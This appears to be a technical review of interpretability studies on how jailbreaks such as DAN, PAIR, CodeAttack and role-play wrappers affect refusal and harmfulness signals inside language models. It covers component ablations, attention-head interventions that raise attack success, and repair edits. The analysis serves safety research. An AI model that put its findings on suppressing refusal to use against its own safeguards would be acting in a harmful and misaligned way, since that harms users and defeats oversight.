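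Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also left their internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A prompt, which doesn't change the weights, could plausibly produce compliance without erasing the signal either. But nobody restored the refusal signal on these jailbreak prompts, so its absence may not have caused the compliance.

### Three attacks with three different profiles

*HARC*, a paper from researchers at Microsoft, Tsinghua University and Southeast University, measures individual attacks along the two directions as groundwork for a training method. DAN gives the model a persona that supposedly has no restrictions. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request until the target answers it. CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

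The researchers computed both directions from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They used only successful jailbreaks and plotted the projections relative to a baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured the projections at layer 27 of 32.

| Attack | Harmfulness before the answer, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal before the answer, Llama-3.1-8B | Both readings before the answer, Qwen2.5-7B |
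|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | Moderate to high |
| PAIR | Negative | Active | Moderate to high |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Close to harmless prompts |

In Llama, DAN prompts have the profile expected if they suppress the refusal direction, which matches what Zhao and colleagues found for some of their jailbreaks. In Qwen, DAN prompts are fairly close to ordinary harmful prompts on both measures, so much of the refusal signal seems to remain. A partial drop in that signal could still be enough to make the model comply, but a plot of positions can't establish that.

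Both models seem to fail to detect the harm in CodeAttack prompts. Harmless requests in the same code format would help test this. If they also score near zero and the harmful ones score no higher, the model has probably failed to detect the harm. If the code format lowers all scores by a similar amount, harmful requests might still score higher than harmless code, even though their scores would look harmless compared with those of ordinary conversation.

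### Both signals return during the answer

The researchers behind *HARC* also wanted to know whether a model recognises harm in its own output. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of answer: refusals, harmful answers and benign answers. Models normally refuse the harmful requests, so the researchers obtained harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. Writing h for each average, they defined two new directions, which they then scaled to unit length:

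answer harmfulness = h(harmful) − h(benign)

answer refusal = h(refusal) − h(harmful)

The second difference compares refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers. Both involve harmful topics, so the topic largely cancels out, unlike in the refusal direction computed from prompts.

In both models, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts scored high on both new directions and clustered with the continuations of ordinary harmful prompts. Answers to CodeAttack prompts showed moderate activation and were separate from the benign answers. *HARC* concludes that the model detects harmful content while generating it, but that the refusal signal comes too late to change the answer.

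The return of the harmfulness signal is plausible because by then the model can attend to the harmful text it has already written, which may be much plainer than the prompt. For CodeAttack, this would explain how a model that didn't detect the harm in the request could partly detect it in the reply.

The refusal result is stranger. The answer-refusal direction points from harmful answers towards refusals, so harmful answers should tend to score low on it, but they don't. One reason may be that the researchers measured each category at its peak token, because different attacks express harm and refusal at different points in the answer. An answer that briefly warns the user and then complies could score high at the peak and low almost everywhere else.

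Qwen's two answer directions, harm and refusal, have a cosine of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama. An activation that rises along one will usually rise along the other, so when harm and refusal both return in Qwen, it is weaker evidence that two separate signals came back.

*HARC* infers from the timing of the refusal signal that it comes too late to stop the answer, but this is a causal claim. Strengthening the signal at successive points in the answer would show when, if ever, the model can still stop. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the signal has no effect because the answer is already under way or because it never had enough influence.

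### Is PAIR a case of routing around?

Among these attacks, PAIR on Llama is the best candidate for routing around the refusal direction. The direction is active before the answer begins and again while the model writes it, but the model still complies.

*HARC* claims in its list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Its results for Llama contradict this, because DAN and CodeAttack suppress that direction but PAIR doesn't. The abstract's claim that jailbreaks suppress either the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction is closer to the data.

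Zhao and colleagues found the same combination of low harmfulness and high refusal in harmless instructions that models refuse by mistake. A PAIR prompt therefore resembles one of these instructions, except that the model answers it. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that activations at the template tokens group by whether the model refuses or answers. Other measurements of PAIR also disagree with this one.

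Finding that the refusal signal is still "active" is also not enough to show that an attack routes around it. If PAIR left the signal at half its level on refused prompts, that drop might still explain why the model complies. Only a test that restores the missing half could show whether it does.

The negative harmfulness reading is also open to doubt. *HARC* attributes it to rewrites that resemble educational or safety-minded questions. Its measurements in Llama show PAIR's harmfulness reading below zero at nearly every layer, and lowest at layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. A sophisticated misjudgment of intent would be surprising in the first few layers, where a token's vector still depends heavily on the token itself. The wording at the end of the prompt may explain the reading instead.

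In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to one-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs and computed a harm direction at the last instruction token. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of that token alone explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the projections onto this direction. A likely reason is that 84% of the harmful instructions used to find the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The direction could therefore have picked up how the instructions end.

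A similar confound could produce much of the harmfulness pattern in *HARC*. DAN prompts typically finish with the original request, so they may end on the same token as the bare harmful prompt. A PAIR rewrite can end differently, and a CodeAttack prompt may end in code. The reply inversion task is good evidence against this explanation for Zhao and colleagues' direction, because a direction that tracked only sentence endings shouldn't make a model call a cake recipe dangerous. But *HARC* computed its own directions, and the larger Llama model may differ from the small ones that Chang and colleagues trained. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts with the same final token would help show whether the confound explains the pattern.

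Rewriting can also change what the user is asking for. If PAIR makes a dangerous request milder and gets a milder answer, a lower harmfulness reading may be partly correct. This is less of a problem with DAN, because the persona prompt usually keeps the request's original wording.

In Qwen, PAIR keeps moderate to high readings on both directions, which fits routing around the refusal direction better than the Llama result does. But *HARC* also reports that PAIR's harmfulness projection is negative in both models. These two statements are compatible only if they use different zero points, since a raw cosine can be negative and still be higher than a baseline. Even then, the claim that the model represents PAIR prompts as less harmful than benign ones would not hold for Qwen when measured relative to that baseline.

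### What a reading at layer 27 can establish

The harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama are most similar around layer 12 and separate in the late layers, which is why *HARC* concentrates on layer 27. That is a sensible layer for finding a difference between the two signals, but the difference is near its largest there. Harmfulness stays active under DAN from layer 12 to layer 28 and stays near zero throughout under CodeAttack, so those two harmfulness results don't depend on a single layer.

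The refusal reading is harder to interpret at layer 27, which lies in the last fifth of the model. Arditi and colleagues left those layers out of their search, and a reading there may reflect only the answer's first word. A successful PAIR prompt that leads the model to begin in the first person might raise the reading without engaging whatever normally produces refusals. Compliance may also be largely determined by this layer, as it was in the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues tested, so a low reading could be a result of that.

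Measuring relative to a baseline shows which way an attack moves the activations, but not how much of the movement comes from the wrapping. The matched harmless prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues use for role-play would help measure that for DAN too. PAIR is harder to match because each rewrite is different.

Chang and colleagues shifted the projection on the refusal direction in one of their small models, using 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They applied the shift at layer 13, at the last prompt token and throughout the answer. With no shift, the model failed to refuse 48% of the time. Lowering the projection by two standard deviations raised this to 74%, and raising it by two standard deviations cut it to 21%. Each intermediate step also moved the rate in the expected direction, so the effect is gradual, and even a partial fall in the projection can matter.

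The researchers then tested whether natural variation in this signal affects which jailbreaks work. Two models trained on the same data from different random seeds are jailbroken by somewhat different prompts. For each prompt, they set one model's projection to the other's value, after putting both on the same scale. This closed 49% of the gap between the models' original agreement and the near-perfect agreement of two models that share a pretraining run. Agreement fell when they assigned the same values to the wrong prompts.

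So the level along the refusal direction causes a good part of the difference in which jailbreaks succeed, at least in models of this size. A second mechanism may explain the other half, although changing one number at one layer may also miss part of the refusal signal. Moving the intervention to layer 11 and the second-to-last prompt token closed only 3% of the gap, an effect indistinguishable from zero.

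## Role-play prompts taken apart piece by piece

In Llama, the DAN persona left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. That comparison doesn't show which part of a role-play prompt lowers refusal, or whether any long fictional setting would have the same effect. To address both problems, Chowdhury and colleagues built role-play prompts from fixed parts and tested them with every harmful request and a matching harmless version of it.

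They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. For each request they wrote a harmless counterpart by hand, keeping the topic, grammatical form and type of output but removing the harmful goal. One AdvBench counterpart is still harmful and another is garbled, but leaving these two out hardly changes the results of the later interventions.

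Four role-play wrappers place the request in a professional setting: an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a simulated attack to test defences, and a historical case study. Each wrapper has a persona before the request, a scenario that frames it, and closing instructions after it. Averaged over the wrappers, refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and benchmark.

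The lowest refusal rate in that starting range is probably an underestimate. For three of the models, Chowdhury and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword screen, and by that count Gemma refused only 52.7% of the plain AdvBench requests. Gemma refused 98.8% in a separate run on 257 AdvBench pairs, where a language model judged the responses. The keyword screen counts a long answer as compliance if it contains several instruction-like phrases, so it may miss refusals that go on to suggest safe alternatives. With both methods, Gemma refused less than 5% of the wrapped requests, so the large drop in refusals is not in doubt. But the internal measurements cover only requests that the model first refused, so the screen excluded nearly half of Gemma's.

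### What the persona, scenario and closing instructions contribute

The researchers ran 257 of the AdvBench pairs and 200 of the HarmBench pairs with all eight combinations of the three parts. The table gives averages over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both benchmarks and all four wrappers. Harmful compliance means the answer gives concrete help towards a harmful goal. The two columns don't add up to 100% because some answers neither refuse nor help.

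| Parts around the request | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No single part of a role-play prompt raises harmful compliance much on its own. The persona adds less than four percentage points by itself, but 31 points when the scenario is already present. It would therefore be misleading to attribute a role-play jailbreak's success to its persona, even though the persona is its most noticeable part.

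Prompts that combine a persona with a scenario are refused almost as often as prompts that combine a scenario with closing instructions, but harmful compliance is 15 points higher with the second combination. Lowering refusal is only part of what a jailbreak needs to do, and the closing instructions may also help by specifying what a full answer should contain.

The exact size of these effects depends on the judge, which marked about 16% of answers in the four-model version of this experiment as uncertain. If every uncertain label were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the closing instructions would still each increase harmful compliance when the other is present. Under the same assumption, the persona's extra contribution to the full wrapper could disappear or reverse.

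### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

To see what happens inside the model, Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful requests with their harmless twins. They averaged the activations over each group and subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful one, first for plain requests and then for wrapped ones. Call the two differences d(plain) and d(wrapped). The measure is

ratio = d(wrapped) · d(plain) / ‖d(plain)‖²

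The ratio is 1 if wrapped harmful and harmless requests differ as much along the plain direction as unwrapped ones do, and 0 if they do not differ along it.

The researchers computed this ratio over the tokens of the request to get *harmfulness retention*, and over the template tokens just before the answer to get *refusal transfer*. They also split the requests into those the model stopped refusing when the wrapper was added and those it still refused. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers, as ranges across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5.

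| Benchmark | Harmfulness retention, refusal ended | Refusal transfer, refusal ended | Refusal transfer, refusal survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

So the difference between harmful and harmless requests largely survives at the request but mostly disappears where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this *safety-relay attenuation*, where the relay is the proposed link between detecting harm and refusing. Qwen3 shows the same drop, to 0.07 on AdvBench, but it refused nothing under the wrappers, so there are no surviving refusals to compare.

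Surviving refusals are rare in the other models too. On AdvBench, the academic wrapper ended 453 of Llama's refusals and left four, and it left none in Gemma or Qwen2.5. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one shared reference direction per model and benchmark, and dropped wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 surviving refusals. Refusal transfer was still 0.22 to 0.45 higher where refusal survived than where it ended, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

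The pattern also appears in Llama-3.1-70B, in Qwen3 when it reasons before answering, and under role-play prompts that language models generated.

High harmfulness retention makes it unlikely that role-play erases the distinction between a harmful request and its harmless twin, but it doesn't show that the model still classifies the wrapped request as harmful. The closing instructions come after the request, so, like an adversarial suffix, they cannot change the activations at the request's tokens and they leave this ratio unchanged. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could change the ratio. The two requests must also differ in some of their words, and part of the difference in activations at the request's tokens may reflect that wording.

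### Why a fall in the ratio need not be a fall in the signal

Even when the model still refused, the original difference on AdvBench had shrunk by about 70%. This may be because a plain harmful request produces far more refusal signal than the model needs to refuse it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain request scores 8 and the model refuses anything above 2. If the same request wrapped in role-play keeps 30% of that signal, it scores 2.4 and is still refused. If it keeps only an eighth, it scores 1 and gets an answer.

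Refusal transfer measures the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, so a smaller ratio can come from a weaker signal on harmful prompts or a stronger signal on harmless ones. The explanation above assumes the first cause. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the study.

| Prompts | Harmful score | Harmless score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
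| Wrapped, harmless score rises | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Wrapped, harmful score falls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

Both wrapped cases have a refusal transfer of 0.125, within the range that Chowdhury and colleagues found on AdvBench. In the first case, the harmless score rises to 6 while the harmful score stays near its original level, so a model that complies has routed around the refusal direction. In the second, the harmful score falls to 1, which fits suppression. A monitor that flags scores of 4 or more would catch the harmful prompt in the first case, but would also wrongly flag the harmless one. It would miss the harmful prompt in the second case.

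The surviving refusals also have different explanations in the two cases. With a ratio of 0.3, the difference is 2.4. If wrapped harmless prompts score 6, the wrapped harmful prompt scores 8.4, slightly more than it scored without the wrapper. Refusal would then have survived without any fall in the signal.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that their ratios don't score harmful and harmless prompts separately, so they can't tell which case applies. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) address a related question in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, where they measured which way a role-play wrapper moves the activations of harmful prompts. In the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the shift had a cosine of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 with the refusal direction, so the wrapper moved harmful prompts further towards refusal. In the attention output alone, before the model adds it to the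 residual stream, the cosine was close to zero.

They also found that a harm detector trained on plain prompts flagged 78% of harmless requests in a jailbreak wrapper, although these requests were worded to sound dangerous. Once its training included wrapped harmless requests, the detector stopped flagging them and still caught every harmful one. A wrapper can thus greatly raise the harm readings of harmless prompts while leaving them distinguishable from harmful ones.

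These results make the rising harmless score a serious possibility, but they don't settle whether it occurs with the four wrappers in the Safety Relay study. Bosco and Srinivasan used different role-play prompts, which succeeded on only 0.5% of requests in Llama. Mistral is the better comparison because it complied with most requests. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that adding a refusal direction estimated in the residual stream restored refusal poorly and often produced garbled text, so a rise along that direction may not mean a stronger tendency to refuse.

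### The missing system message

The plain and wrapped prompts in the ratio measurements differ in more than the role-play. For Llama and both Qwen models, the plain prompts came with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the wrapped prompts had none. Some of the change could therefore come from removing that message.

The system message can't explain the behaviour, because the experiment with eight combinations kept it the same throughout and refusal still collapsed. Gemma's chat template doesn't accept a system message, so neither set of prompts had one, which makes Gemma a check on the internal measurements. On AdvBench, its refusal transfer was 0.11 where refusal ended and 0.26 where it survived, close to Llama's values.

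A study of behaviour suggests what a system message is likely to change. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models system prompts with different safety priorities. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones (discriminability) from its general readiness to refuse (the criterion). Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F the share of safe ones, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

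discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower criterion means the model refuses more requests of every kind. After accounting for other factors, the type of system prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variance in the criterion, but only 8% in discriminability.

Discriminability and refusal transfer are both differences between harmful and harmless requests, while the criterion is closer to an overall level. By analogy, the missing system message is more likely to have distorted the plain refusal rates than the ratios. But the analogy is loose, because Gupta and Tanwisuth measured answers rather than activations, and their system prompts gave explicit safety instructions.

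### Restoring the lost difference

The ratios are correlational, so Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to reverse the change. Their *repair* adds the lost difference, multiplied by a strength α, to each template token before the answer:

x′ = x + α [d(plain) − d(wrapped)]

In Llama, the best setting restored refusal on 100% of the requests where role-play had ended it, for all four wrappers and on both benchmarks. The best settings restored 76% to 100% in Gemma and 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5. Results in Qwen3 varied widely. On AdvBench, repair raised refusal by at least 99 points for two wrappers but by only 0.2 points for the military one.

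These figures are the most favourable the method could give, because the researchers computed the added vector, chose the layer and strength, and measured the effect on the same requests. They describe the search as exploratory. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best strengths were between 1.5 and 3, so the vector added back more than the wrapper had removed.

Even at a strength of 1, repair would not show whether the wrapper suppressed the refusal direction or routed around it, because refusal might well return in both cases. In the illustrative example, the lost difference is 7, so the repair adds 7. If the wrapper had lowered the harmful score to 1, this would bring it back to 8. If the wrapper had left the score at 7, it would rise to 14, far above the level at which the model normally refuses.

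The opposite test weakened the plain direction in harmful requests without role-play, and models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. The largest effects again came at strengths of 2 or more, which reverse the component instead of just removing it. In Qwen3, the same kind of edit lowered refusal on AdvBench by at most 6.4 points.

### The cost to harmless requests

A second set of edits is better designed. Chowdhury and colleagues computed the average change that adding one part of the wrapper makes to the activations at the template tokens, then scaled it up and subtracted it from the activations of other prompts. They chose the settings on development requests and tested them on 258 reserved ones. When the prompt had no persona, subtracting the scenario's change cut harmful compliance by 54.5 points in Llama, 71.7 in Gemma, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3.

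The same edit raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a similar problem for its attack on answer openings, where the settings that best restored refusal also made the model refuse 40–50% of harmless requests.

Llama's results differed sharply between two neighbouring layers, which the average doesn't show. At layer 12, the edit cut compliance with harmful requests by 25 to 31 points and raised refusals of harmless ones by about one point or less. At layer 13, it cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points and raised harmless refusals by about 66. The direction mostly seems to control how readily the model refuses requests in general, harmful or harmless, although the milder edit at layer 12 was fairly selective.

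The edit's effect on Gemma's answers to harmless requests is also hard to judge from the refusal rate alone. The military wrapper had already spoiled most of these answers before the edit. Only 9% were useful, and 82% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit at layer 21, Gemma refused every harmless request, yet 43% of its answers were useful, because a refusal can include a helpful alternative.

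### Three attention heads in Llama

Adding an average vector applies the same shift to every request. In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues also tried replacing a component's output at the template tokens with what it had produced for the same request when the persona was removed from the simulated-attack wrapper.

Three attention heads at layer 15 had the largest effect. Replacing their outputs with those from the version without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points on the 258 held-out requests (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusal by 62.8 points. Random groups of three heads from the same layer had no such effect unless they included one of the selected heads. For the closing instructions, the most influential component was the feed-forward part of layer 10, where the same kind of replacement cut harmful compliance by 33.3 points.

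Of the 258 "reserved" requests, 230 had already appeared in the team's earlier analyses, which could have influenced where they looked. The effect is still much better established than the repair results, because the team had chosen the heads before this test and got nearly the same figure, 55.5 points, on a separate set of 128 requests.

Replacing the heads' outputs raised refusal of harmless requests by only 0.4 points, but this doesn't show that the edit preserves good answers. Only 14% of the unedited answers to these requests were useful, and the judge marked 31% as helping with something harmful. The edit could plausibly still be selective, unlike the average vector, because the replacement comes from the same request, so a harmless request gets back activations that did not lead to refusal.

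The reverse replacement had a smaller effect. Putting the heads' outputs from the version with the scenario into the version without it raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points. Replacing these heads' outputs is therefore enough to undo much of the scenario's effect, but not to reproduce most of it.

Attempts to explain what the heads do were less successful. One possibility was that they distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, and moving their outputs from prompts requesting one to prompts requesting the other did change the answers. But swapping outputs between differently worded requests for analysis also changed harmful compliance, by as much as 25 points. When the researchers looked for later components that passed the effects on, the candidates did no better than nearby controls. They say their results show combined influence, not a pathway, and leave open whether the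 heads act through the difference that refusal transfer measures.

### Suppression, or a persona that outweighs refusal?

The Safety Relay results fit suppression better than non-recognition. Harmful requests wrapped in role-play remain distinct from their harmless counterparts, and changing a few activations at the template tokens restores refusal without changing the request. The evidence against routing around the refusal direction is weaker, because neither refusal transfer nor repair measures how strong the refusal signal is on a successful role-play prompt.

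There is also evidence that a persona can do more than lower the refusal signal. Bosco and Srinivasan tested a strong persona attack on Mistral-7B that succeeded on 97% of requests. Strengthening refusal in the attention output reduced the success rate to 77%, removing the component that the persona had added reduced it to 96%, and doing both reduced it to 5%. If the attack worked only by lowering the refusal signal, strengthening that signal should have been enough, unless it wasn't strengthened sufficiently. They couldn't rule out that possibility because strengthening it further made the text degenerate.

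*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a similar result without a jailbreak prompt. Pushing Llama's activations towards a compliant persona cut refusal from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction in late layers partly restored refusal, but adding it in early layers didn't help. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%, and removing a random direction changed nothing. This suggests a persona can override a refusal signal the model has already computed. However, an artificial push may be stronger than anything a prompt produces, and in the Safety Relay study the persona contributed least to the full wrapper.

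The scenario and closing instructions in a role-play prompt may therefore weaken the refusal signal, and the persona may outweigh what remains. Reporting the projection separately for harmful and harmless requests, with and without each part of the wrapper, would show how much each process contributes.

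## Attention heads that stay active when an attack succeeds

Chowdhury and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, not the strength of the refusal signal during successful jailbreaks. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, an ICML 2026 talk, makes the most direct claim that much of that signal survives. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, the middle layers stay active along the refusal direction while the model gives a harmful answer. The researchers argue that attacks suppress a few attention heads, mostly in early layers, and leave other safety signals in place.

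The researchers started with about 10,000 attack prompts from several methods, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks by altering and recombining earlier ones, and many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. The researchers kept an attack only if the model refused the original request and answered the attacked version. That left 378 pairs of original and attacked requests for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

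The filter removes failed attacks, which would have been a useful comparison. If the same heads are just as suppressed when an attack fails, their suppression can't explain why other attacks succeed. The analysis also pools all the attack methods, which may work in different ways.

### Tracing the refusal direction back to individual heads

The researchers computed the refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, at layer 12 in Llama-3 and layer 14 in Llama-2. They then estimated how much each attention head up to that layer contributes to the direction.

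An attention head copies information in two steps. Its value matrix W_V turns each token's vector into a shorter one, and its output matrix W_O turns the weighted sum of these short vectors back into a full-length vector, which the head adds to the residual stream. Both steps are linear, so a direction r in the output can be traced backwards through them:

head direction = W_Oᵀ r

input direction = W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ r

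The more a head's internal activation points along the head direction, the more the head writes along r. The input direction is the corresponding pattern in the vectors the head reads. The researchers summed the input directions of all heads in a layer, used the result as r for the layer below, and repeated this down to layer 0. A head's score on a prompt is the dot product of its head direction and its activation at the end of the instruction.

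As the paper describes it, this calculation follows only paths that pass through another head at every layer between an early head and layer 12. But an early head's output stays in the residual stream, so it can also reach layer 12 without passing through any other head. The scores for the earliest heads leave out this important direct path and reflect only a long indirect one.

The researchers acknowledge that the calculation also omits normalisation and the feed-forward parts. They argue that normalisation should hardly change how heads rank against each other, because it rescales a token's whole vector at once. That is reasonable within one prompt, but the study compares scores between prompts, and an attack can change the vector's length. The rescaling can be large. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), normalisation alone offset around 30% of a removed head's direct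 effect on average.

The researchers leave out the feed-forward layers because their nonlinearity makes exact tracing difficult. But *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) attributes about 23% of the direct push towards refusal words in Qwen3-8B to these layers, measured on politically sensitive prompts.

### How the researchers sorted the heads

For each head, the researchers compared the distributions of scores on harmless prompts, harmful prompts the model refused, and successful attacks. They measured the overlap between two distributions as the area under both curves, which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

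They first kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. If such a head's scores on harmful prompts and attacks overlapped by more than 0.5, they counted it as stable. Otherwise, they called it an *adversarially compromised head* if its average score was lower under attack, and a *safety-aligned head* if it was higher.

| Model | Heads analysed | Stable | Compromised | Safety-aligned |
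|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the compromised heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the safety-aligned heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12.

The existence of safety-aligned heads is only weak evidence that safety signals survive an attack. The researchers selected these heads because they scored higher under attack, and some heads will score higher and others lower whenever a prompt changes a lot. The stable heads are more informative because there are so many of them, but the researchers also sorted these by their scores under attack. Sorting the heads on one group of attacks and testing them on another would avoid this circularity.

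The rule also compares attacks only with refused harmful prompts. A head that scores far below its harmless average on harmful prompts, and slightly below that average under attack, would count as safety-aligned without signalling refusal. The number of heads in each group depends heavily on the cutoff. In Llama-3-8B, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of compromised heads from 7 to 45, although the researchers report that their main conclusions hold across this range.

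Some compromised heads are in layer 0, where the vectors contain nothing yet about the surrounding text, so a lower score there may only reflect a change in vocabulary.

### Pushing a few early heads away from refusal

The researchers tested an intervention on plain harmful requests, which the two smaller models almost always refuse. At the end of the instruction, they subtracted a multiple of the head direction from the activation of each chosen head. Intervening on eight compromised heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Intervening on all the compromised heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with only 4.0% and 10.2% for random heads.

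Intervening on eight heads in Llama-3-70B raised its success rate only from about 6% to 7% on 50 requests, and it took around 40 heads to exceed 95%. The researchers analysed four times as many heads in that model, so the share they had to change was similar, at 2.3% compared with 1.9% in Llama-3-8B.

*Robust Harmful Features* calls this intervention ablation, but it subtracts a fixed amount rather than switching the heads off, so it can leave a head writing against refusal. This difference probably matters a lot, because switching safety heads off did little in *Attention Is Where You Attack*. Frank found that disabling one important head in Phi-4-mini left 32 of 33 refusals intact, while disabling ten heads across several layers left eight. Other components may compensate for a missing head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found such compensation after removing whole attention layers from a language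 model.

Removing attention heads can still weaken refusal if they are chosen well. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports significantly higher attack success after removing selected heads from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B.

The researchers chose the size of the subtraction because smaller amounts did little and larger ones made the text unstable. They did not match it to what a real attack takes away, so the experiment shows that subtracting enough from these heads produces compliance, but not that the milder change in a real jailbreak would. They say that suppressing these heads is sufficient but may not be the only way attacks work. A test that restores the same heads during a jailbreak is still missing.

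### The attack text accounts for most of the difference

The researchers then split each head's score into two contributions, one from the original request and one from the text the attack adds. They measured both in standard deviations from the head's average on harmless prompts.

The request's own tokens contributed about the same to both kinds of head, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The attack text contributed around −1.5 to the compromised heads and +1.5 to the safety-aligned heads. In Llama-3-70B, the figures were about −4 and +2.

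The compromised heads' values are negative, well below their average on harmless prompts. If the attack only drew attention away from the request towards neutral text, the values should fall to about that average. The attack text therefore seems to make the heads write against refusal, which could help explain why pushing a head in the wrong direction has more effect than switching it off.

The positive values cast doubt on the name "robust harmful features", because the heads' activity comes almost entirely from the attack text. If the heads were still responding to the harmful request, its tokens should account for much of that activity. The heads may instead be detecting something suspicious about jailbreak wording, or reacting to long and unusual prompts.

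Harmless requests in the same attack text would help settle this, but the head analysis doesn't include any. The omission matters because Bosco and Srinivasan found that a harm detector flagged most harmless requests placed in a jailbreak wrapper.

### How much activity survives in the middle layers?

The researchers measured the surviving signal by averaging the absolute activation of heads in the middle layers. They compared refused harmful requests with successful attacks, then suppressed the safety-aligned heads during the attacks.

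| Model | Refused harmful requests | Successful attacks | Attacks with safety-aligned heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

The attack alone reduces this activity by 44% in Llama-2-7B, 28% in Llama-3-8B and 11% in Llama-3-70B. The drops are substantial in the two smaller models, where the attack reduces activity more than suppressing the safety-aligned heads afterward does. The suppression experiment also measured only activation, so it doesn't show that the safety-aligned heads help the model refuse.

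Taking absolute values is also a problem because a head that pushes against refusal then counts as much as one that pushes towards it. Suppose four heads write 3, 2, 2 and 1 units along the refusal direction on a refused prompt. Their total is 8 and their mean absolute activation is 2. If an attack reverses the signs of the last two, the heads write 3, 2, −2 and −1. The mean absolute activation is still 2, but the total falls to 2.

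Such reversals are plausible here because the researchers report that attacks make some heads strongly positive and others strongly negative. The average can therefore stay high even if the refusal signal in the residual stream has mostly disappeared. The comparison also lacks a figure for harmless prompts, so we can't tell how much of the remaining activity these heads would produce on any prompt.

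### Other measurements of heads in Llama-2

Two other studies of Llama-2-7B appear to disagree. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the eight heads that write most along the refusal direction. Together, these heads contributed much less under three types of attack, including AutoDAN and an improved version of GCG, than on the original requests. The most influential heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. *Robust Harmful Features* emphasises the activity that remains in those layers.

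In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tracked the attention head that most favours "Sorry" on harmful requests and the one that most favours "Sure" on harmless requests. They scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its normal level on harmful requests for the first head and on harmless requests for the second.

| Prompt | "Sorry" head | "Sure" head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 1.00 | −0.02 |
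| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |

DeepInception seems to suppress the refusal head. Under GCG, the refusal head is fully active, but so is the affirmation head, which seems to outweigh the refusal signal. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) also supports the idea that components compete. Switching off some heads during a jailbreak made the attack succeed more often, while switching off others made it succeed less often.

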